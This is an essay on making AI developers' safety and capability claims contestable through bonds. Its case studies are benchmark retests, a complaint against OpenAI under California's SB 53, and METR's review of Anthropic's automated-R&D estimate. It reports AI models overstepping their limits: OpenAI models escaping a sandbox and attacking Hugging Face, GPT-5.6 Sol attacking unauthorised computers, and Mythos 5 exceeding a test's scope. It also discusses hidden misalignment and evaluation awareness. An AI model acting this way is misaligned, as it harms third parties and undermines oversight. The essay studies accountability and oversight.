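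The secrecy is useful because developers could train their models on published questions. A trusted organisation could keep the questions private and run a retest for any challenger who paid for it. Epoch AI could do this under its current agreement, although challengers might reasonably want an organisation with no financial ties to the developer.

The model also has to remain available. OpenAI never released the December version of o3. Epoch AI tested the released version, which OpenAI plans to shut down for outside programmers on 11 December 2026, less than 20 months after its release. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a model, but a preview model may get only about two weeks. A developer with a bond at stake would have to keep the tested version running until the challenge window closed and any dispute ended.

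The cost of a retest depends heavily on the settings. With a limit of 1 million tokens per question and GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, one run through the 285 private problems in the three easier tiers would cost at most about $14,000. Someone who already suspects a false score could afford that, but it is too much for routine checking if a check earns only $2,500 on average, as in the earlier example with one false claim in twenty.

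Repeating a high-compute result could cost far more. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reports that the December version of o3 cost $6,677 to run on 400 ARC puzzles in its cheaper mode, and that the expensive mode used about 172 times as much compute. If the cost rose in proportion, the expensive run came to about $1.1 million. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize later thought the cost might be around $30,000 per puzzle, or $12 million for all 400. Few challengers could pay that, so a developer could protect a doubtful score by choosing expensive settings. A cryptographic proof that the named model produced the answers would make a retest unnecessary, but someone with access to the answer key would still have to grade the answers.

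Scores are therefore the easiest claims to judge, but they can be hard to challenge. Some newer tests avoid the problem of secret questions. One, from Epoch AI, has 68 open mathematical problems, each stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Because the problems are unsolved, there are no answers to leak. If a developer publishes a proof, anyone can check it without access to the model or a private answer key. The check doesn't show how much human help the model had, and a mistake in translating a problem into Lean could make it easier than the original.

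### Scores on safety tests

OpenAI claimed that o3 was good at math, so a lower retest score would count against the claim. In many safety claims, a developer instead says that its model is bad at something dangerous, and a challenger tries to get a higher score. If FrontierMath had measured a dangerous skill, a score of 10% would have been reassuring, but a score of 25% with extra compute would have been concerning. The compute limit in such an assertion should be at least as high as a serious attacker could afford. Otherwise, the developer could keep its bond even if the model was dangerous.

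Safety tests can also be very short. In one category of harmful requests, OpenAI tested o4-mini, a smaller model released with o3, on 30 prompts, and it correctly refused 28. The standard error of that score is about 4.6 percentage points, and one different answer would change the score by 3.3 points.

The choice of questions can matter even more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 39% on a new version built with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen some of the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit.

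OpenAI also built a test of whether a model attacks computers outside its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. To contest these figures, an outsider would need OpenAI's test and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards.

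## A disputed safety commitment: the complaint against OpenAI under California law

Developers also promise to follow procedures, such as putting certain safeguards in place before they use a dangerous model. An outsider who has the wording of such a promise and some evidence of what the company did can contest it without running the model. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore California law. OpenAI denied the accusation. Most of the relevant facts were public, and the two sides disagreed mainly about what one entry in a table meant.

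### The disputed entry

The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what follows from a High rating. One column describes the risks, and the next lists the safeguards. For cybersecurity, the relevant passages are:

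- **Risks:** "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's ability to manage all other risks.
- **Safeguards:** "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment.

A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

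The condition about autonomy appears only in the risk column. The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, to mean that any model with a High cybersecurity rating would need the safeguards before OpenAI used it widely. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It had explained this in a note in the system card, where it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

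Both sides can cite other parts of the framework. In OpenAI's favour, the column heading calls the safeguards "guidelines", and staff are supposed to choose safeguards by working out how a risk could arise in a particular deployment. If the risk requires autonomy, a model without it may not need the safeguard.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, but a judge could reasonably choose either. A second table already requires a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating, so the disputed entry would add very little on OpenAI's reading. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can make when reporting on its safeguards against a misaligned model, which suggests that OpenAI should demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the report rather than use it as a reason to skip the report. Ten months before the dispute,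 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

### What the public evidence could settle

On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's own statements are nearly enough to establish a violation. The company treated the model as High and was monitoring its use by staff. It also acknowledged that this monitoring didn't happen in real time, so it couldn't prevent harm well enough to support a full report on safeguards for internal use. A challenger would still have to show that the internal use was "large-scale".

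On OpenAI's reading, the case depends on how autonomous the model was. The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxies and the judgement of its own experts. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, a security company, gave it.

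The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't definitively prove that the model lacked autonomy. That would be enough for a challenger to win if OpenAI had the burden of proof, but probably not if the challenger had to prove that the model was autonomous. A bonded promise would therefore have to specify who must prove what.

### What California's law requires

OpenAI adopted the Preparedness Framework voluntarily. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to have a safety framework and to follow it. It defines them as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are the parts that matter most here:

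- **Frameworks:** A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. These are risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The developer may change the framework, but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.
- **Statements:** It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.
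- **Penalties:** A violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.
- **Whistleblowers:** Employees who work on serious risks may report violations or dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The developer must not retaliate, and a large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

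The good-faith exemption covers statements but not the duty to follow the framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might excuse its claim to have complied, but not its failure to put the required safeguards in place.

The whistleblower rules don't specifically protect an employee who gives evidence to a group like the Midas Project, and they would offer little protection to one who helped a bonded challenger.

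### Ten months without a ruling

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have announced a decision on the complaint.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the attackers clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack involved newer models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous. But with a ruling in the spring, OpenAI could have known whether it needed the safeguards for later models with a High rating, however autonomous they were.

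OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the attack, before any ruling. In August, it paused its largest planned run of one type of training and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It has since begun monitoring its Astra model for misalignment whenever the model works as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The monitors can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity, which the monitoring OpenAI described in February could not do.

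The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. In May, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework, which defines risk tiers for several dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview and final versions, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project objected that that framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

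Anyone can read the system cards to check whether the tiers are missing. Whether OpenAI had to assign them is less clear, because the new framework commits it to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". If OpenAI did assign tiers, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results. Otherwise, a court would have to decide whether assigning them was "practicable".

On 16 November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. Its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered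 changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The law's reporting duty mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

Private groups may have another way to sue. Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against OpenAI and four other developers. The nonprofits are asking for court orders and can't collect SB 53's penalties.

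### How the law compares with a bonded challenge

| | SB 53 | Bonded challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | Anyone can complain, but only the Attorney General can sue | Anyone who posts a bond |
| What the complainant risks and gains | No money either way | A bond and a reward |
| What the developer risks | Up to $1 million per violation, after a lawsuit | A bond it has already deposited |
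| Who decides | A court | A judge named in advance |
| Access to private evidence | Subpoenas and whistleblowers | Whatever the terms provide |
| Deadline for an answer | None | Set in the terms |

The Midas Project could complain without risking any money, which matters when the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose a challenger sees a 50% chance that the judge will adopt its reading. If the reward is $50,000, the challenger would lose $25,000 on average with a $100,000 bond but gain $12,500 with a $25,000 bond. Disputed wording often has two plausible readings, so a scheme meant to settle such disputes should keep the challenger's bond small. The challenger's other costs may also be low, since this dispute required careful reading but no expensive tests.

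SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. A developer that earned an extra $100 million by breaking a promise would keep $99 million after paying the maximum penalty for a single violation. Several violations, a court order or damage to the company's reputation could cost much more, but a bond could put a larger sum at risk from the start.

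The state has a better chance of getting private evidence, although subpoenas don't always work quickly. The Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The judge in a bonded challenge would normally have no subpoena power, but the terms could require the developer to hand over specific records or lose the bond.

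A bonded challenge would also produce an answer by a known date. News of the Midas Project's first complaint came five days after OpenAI published the system card, so even a one-week challenge window would have been long enough. But part of its September complaint concerned a preview released in June, and a one-week window for that release would have closed months earlier.

### Clearer promises or vaguer ones

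A bond could encourage developers to write clearer safety commitments, because they would want to know what might cost them money. This incentive would be strongest if the judge interpreted unclear wording against the developer, as courts often do with insurers. A developer that posts a bond to win trust also gains little if nobody can tell what the bond covers.

Developers sometimes ask for stricter rules. Fortune (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI urged California to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and evaluate models. Such a law would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, whereas a developer that backed a specific promise with a bond might be the only one to bear the cost.

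Developers have an incentive to promise less, because they lose money only if they break their written commitments. Johnston told Forlini that under SB 53, "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company names as its framework under SB 53, gives some evidence of this. The second of its three cybersecurity tiers repeats most of the old definition of "High", but in the section on safety mitigations OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations", without the old requirement about misalignment. The third tier closely matches the old "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the mitigations section, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but doesn't repeat the promise to halt development.

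OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, which it says goes beyond legal requirements in some situations. Bonds might lead to a similar split, in which developers back a cautious promise with a bond and make more ambitious promises without one.

The penalties may not explain the new wording, since OpenAI also wrote the document to meet European rules. Vague promises also predate SB 53. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already concluded that the older document "isn't much of a commitment". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion before the law took effect.

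Vaguer promises seem more likely if developers draft the terms alone and get the benefit of the doubt. An outside body could counter this by setting minimum terms for a bonded promise. For example, OpenAI could have promised the following:

*Before more than 100 employees can use a model that we treat as High in cybersecurity, we will complete a safeguards report on misalignment, whether or not the model has long-range autonomy.*

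OpenAI could publish a digital fingerprint of the report before employees started using the model, then show the report to the judge if someone challenged the promise. The judge would need to check only the date, the number of users and whether the report covered the required topics. But OpenAI could keep its bond by writing a poor report on time. If the promise also covered the quality of the safeguards, the judge would have to assess technical evidence that the public might never see.

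## A risk estimate built on private evidence: Anthropic's August 2026 report on automated R&D

Outsiders could contest OpenAI's promise because most of the relevant facts were public. They could not contest Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's research, because the number is uncertain and Anthropic keeps most of the evidence private.

Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (reported in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on that factor. METR, which read a private version of the report, later judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and on 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. A judge would have struggled to justify slashing a bond over the August claim, even though it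 looks like a false claim that outsiders caught.

### How Anthropic defines the threshold

The threshold is an early warning of a feedback loop in which AI models help to build better models, which then speed up research even more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new version of the threshold among the changes to the company's policy since its previous report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

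1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Because of the words "or expects", Anthropic can meet the threshold before any existing model has doubled the pace of progress.

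The threshold concerns how fast models improve, which can differ greatly from how fast people work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to Brinsa, staff in informal polls in October estimated that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12 on average. Both figures are compatible with models improving only twice as fast, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

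Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, explains how large the gap could be. Suppose half of progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times as much research work. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 as researchers use up the easier ideas.

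A bonded assertion that AI speeds up research "by less than a factor of 2" would therefore have to specify what is being sped up. The claim was probably false by a wide margin for researchers' work, while for the pace at which models improve, the factor was very close to 2.

### What METR could see and publish

METR's investigation lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people. METR held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

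Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR received more access than it expected. That access included test scores for unreleased models. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance. The public couldn't test them either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that appeared more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's top model at the time.

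METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material, so readers could at least tell where evidence was missing.

Other reviews had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August report's section on misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Still, the public can't infer much from the absence of a critical review when the developer has a veto.

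Greater access may also lead to more redactions, because evaluators see more information that a company wants to protect. In its pilot with four companies earlier in the year, METR reported that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where noted. But in November, the redactions covered most of the key evidence.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside review of the risk reports. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not asked for one when the August report came out. METR's work therefore depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

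### An estimate just below 2

The private version of the report expressed more uncertainty than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

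Anthropic did admit some doubt in the public report. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. The Next Web adds that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated, meaning models scored so well that the tests no longer registered improvements.

METR's own estimate was also close to 2. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa give the main figures:

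| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The benchmark analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed spread of difficulty among the test tasks, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned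 to benchmarks than its rivals'.

The baselines also differ. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, while METR compared recent progress with the average trend over about a year and a half. If Anthropic was unusually slow for part of that time, METR's ratio would be higher than the one in the policy.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI made experiments quicker to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

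The threshold requires only that overall progress doubles and that AI is a plausible cause. If progress doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, then on a simple calculation AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. The statement that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of 2 could therefore be true even if Anthropic had met the threshold.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models covered by the report, those of 15 July, was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then. A bond on the risk level would therefore have been safer than one on the threshold.

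### What Anthropic said in November

In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its second amendment, filed on 10 November, said it had met the threshold. The grounds it gave, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), were "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than what it had observed from current models.

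A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

For the same reason, the November filing doesn't show that the August report was false. Anthropic could have been right that the pace of progress had not yet doubled, then changed its expectations as new results came in. To win a bond, a challenger would have had to show that by the summer the pace had doubled or Anthropic already expected it to. Proof of that expectation would have to come from Anthropic's internal forecasts.

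US securities law already lets investors sue over materially false statements in a final prospectus, so a company can lose money over them, somewhat as it would with a bond. But to sue, investors generally have to own the shares and have suffered a loss, so an outside researcher could not earn money just by exposing an error.

### When a conclusion is right but unsupported

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report found the claim of very low risk inadequately supported. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR's finding shows why a judge would need a ruling other than "true" or "false".

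METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. In its broader argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

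METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but because of evidence that emerged later. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model doing so. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

It would therefore have been fair to rule the conclusion "unsupported" but wrong to rule it "false". A challenger could have shown that it was unsupported without any private access, by pointing to gaps in the published argument such as the neglect of partial automation. Proving it false would have required showing that the risk was higher than Anthropic had estimated.

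A bond could cover this second kind of fault if the developer asserted that a competent reader would accept the conclusion from the published evidence alone. But that test would be too strict for claims that rest on sensitive information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's own November findings might also fail this test, since readers can't see most of the evidence behind them.

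The miscounted response was an error of fact, and a challenger with the survey data could have proved it. But taking a large bond for a mistake that may not have changed the conclusion would be excessive. If a bond covered every sentence in a long report, challengers would gain more by looking for small errors than by examining the main argument. The assertion would need to list the conclusions it covered, with smaller penalties for minor errors.

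A bond would also have to stay attached to the version that the developer first published. Otherwise, the developer could correct a fault during a dispute and keep the bond. METR released two reviews of the February report, one of the report as it first received it and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended the original review to readers.

### Who could have challenged the August claim

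In August, an outsider had little reason to think that Anthropic's figure was too low. The company's published figures on code were not enough to show whether it was. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate from them how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, but others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work can't go faster, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output.

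Staff surveys were no easier to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the question it asked staff, how long they spent answering, and its own estimate of a precisely defined quantity.

The public test scores also fit several explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anyone who agreed would have expected Anthropic to win a dispute over whether the factor was below 2.

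Outsiders still disagree after reading METR's findings. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, raises another objection. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If Anthropic simply adopted the same kind of training later, AI assistance might not be the main cause of its speedup.

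METR agrees that other factors mattered in late 2025 but thinks AI has since become the main one. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this belief. The objection bears directly on the threshold's second condition, and outsiders can't see the evidence that might answer it.

People inside Anthropic knew more, but an employee who used confidential data to win a challenge could lose their job or face a lawsuit. METR had the best evidence of any outsider but no financial stake in the result. If it had stood to profit from finding a claim false, its conclusions would have been easier to dismiss. A developer might also refuse to invite evaluators who could earn money by challenging its claims.

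Timing would have been another obstacle. A one-week challenge window that opened when news of the report appeared on 14 August would have closed on 21 August, only nine days after METR started work. METR published its findings almost twelve weeks after the report. Its investigation took roughly 27 person-weeks, and a challenger would have had to pay for that work without knowing whether the claim was false.

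### How a judge might have ruled

Suppose Anthropic had posted a bond on the claim that its models were improving less than twice as fast as before, and a judge could see everything METR saw. If METR's main estimate of 1.9 is the middle of the likely range, and its 95% interval is a rough guide to the probabilities on either side, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure was at least 2. This rough calculation uses data up to October, but a judge would also have to decide whether the pace had already doubled by July.

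At a 40% probability that the pace had doubled, the ruling depends on who has to prove what. Anthropic would keep its bond if the challenger had to show that the pace had probably doubled, but would lose it if Anthropic had to show with 90% confidence that the pace had not.

More data would not easily settle the matter. METR's interval is about as wide as one with a standard error of 0.33. Distinguishing 1.97 from 2 with reasonable confidence would require a standard error of about 0.015. If the standard error shrank with sample size as it does in an ordinary survey, that would take almost 500 times as much data. Even then, the judge would have to choose among analyses that fit about equally well but produced estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

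Other assertions about the same estimate would have been easier to judge:

| Bonded assertion | What the judge would examine | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Progress was less than twice as fast | All the evidence on the pace of progress | Depends on the burden of proof |
| Anthropic's central estimate was below 2 | The private report | Anthropic keeps the bond |
| There was less than a 20% chance that the factor was 2 or more | The private report and METR's analysis | Anthropic probably loses |
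| The public report conveyed the doubts in the private one | The two versions side by side | Uncertain |
| Catastrophic risk from the July models was low | The risk assessment as a whole | Anthropic probably keeps the bond |

The second assertion is easy to defend but doesn't help much in judging whether the estimate was good. The third is more useful because Anthropic would have had to state how sure it was. Its private report called a factor above 2 "plausible", which would be hard to reconcile with a probability below 20%.

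A close estimate could also attract opportunistic challenges. Suppose the judge was 40% likely to rule against Anthropic and the reward was $50,000. A challenger who posted a $100,000 bond would lose $40,000 on average, but one who posted a $25,000 bond would gain $5,000. Small bonds help people contest ambiguous promises, but here a small bond would make it profitable to challenge a claim that was more likely true than false.

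An honest developer would not want to post a large bond on such a claim. It might publish a range instead, such as "between 1.5 and 2.8 times, with a real chance that we have passed 2". That would have been more informative than "not yet by a factor of 2". The developer could lose part of the bond if the judge's estimate fell outside the range, and more if it fell far outside. The scheme would also have to discourage very wide ranges, since a developer that claimed a factor between 1 and 10 would almost never be wrong.

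### What a ruling could make public

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, gave the same reason and added that the information had commercial value, according to Brinsa. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

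There is a good safety reason to keep this evidence private. If rivals learned which uses of AI had sped up Anthropic's research, they could copy them, which would hasten the feedback loop that the threshold is meant to warn about. But the strongest evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold may also be the most useful to rivals, so the argument for secrecy applies most to the evidence that outsiders most need to check. Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping this information private.

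METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A judge in a bonded dispute could read the evidence in confidence and publish only a ruling, an estimate with its range, and a list of the findings that depended on sealed evidence. METR published roughly the same information without a bond. A bond would have added a payment and a binding decision, but the public would still have had to trust whoever saw the evidence.

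The terms could reduce that reliance. On the day it published the report, Anthropic could have posted digital fingerprints of the private version and the data behind it, so a judge could later confirm that nobody had changed either the report or the data. An independent person could decide which redactions were necessary, and Anthropic could have to release the rest after a year or two, when it would be less useful to rivals. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful remedy, a congressional subpoena requiring Anthropic to hand over METR's full report.

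Comparing the public report with the private one would require sharing much less secret evidence. A judge could check whether the public version left out doubts that would matter to a reader, without estimating the pace of research. This would take far less work than METR's investigation. But hardly anyone outside Anthropic would know when the two versions differed, so a challenge would be unlikely. The judge would therefore have to compare the two versions of every report, or of a random selection of reports, whether or not anyone had posted a bond.

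## A claim that a danger is absent: misalignment assessments and prizes for breaking safeguards

A judge with enough private data could at least have estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. In the August report, Anthropic also argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, widespread form of misalignment that it doesn't know about. This claim is harder to judge, because an outsider could refute it only by finding the hidden problem, and failing to find one proves little. In 2025, Anthropic gave outsiders a much better chance of refuting a different claim that a danger was absent, by offering prizes to anyone who could get past its safeguards.

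### Four reasons to think nothing is hidden

Anthropic builds its assessment of misalignment from eight claims, the third of which is "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in most situations. Anthropic separately assesses context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some. It supports the third claim with four kinds of evidence:

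| Evidence | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed adversarially | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training that produced these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Its alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

No single line of evidence is enough to show that misalignment is "very unlikely", so the claim depends on how the four lines combine. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model has hidden misalignment, and each line of evidence cuts the odds to a third of what they were. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption, together they may be little stronger than one, which would leave the probability near 25%. They probably overlap somewhat, because Anthropic's experience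 with earlier models and its assessment of the new ones both depend on its ability to notice misalignment.

Anthropic lists four limitations. Models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. They might also recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks (evaluation awareness), and some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm if a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, so its overall rating of low risk relies heavily on the third claim.

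In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with voluntarily revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. A bond could discourage this openness if challengers could use each admission to win money.

### What METR's review adds

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review for METR, which was subject to Anthropic's veto, as "relatively lightweight". According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

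The reviewers had only the internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but they had no independent evidence about whether its models were hiding anything. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which nobody could trust if Claude had the kind of misalignment in question.

### What would count as a counterexample

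In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August, ten days before Anthropic published the risk report, which covers Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of those runs.

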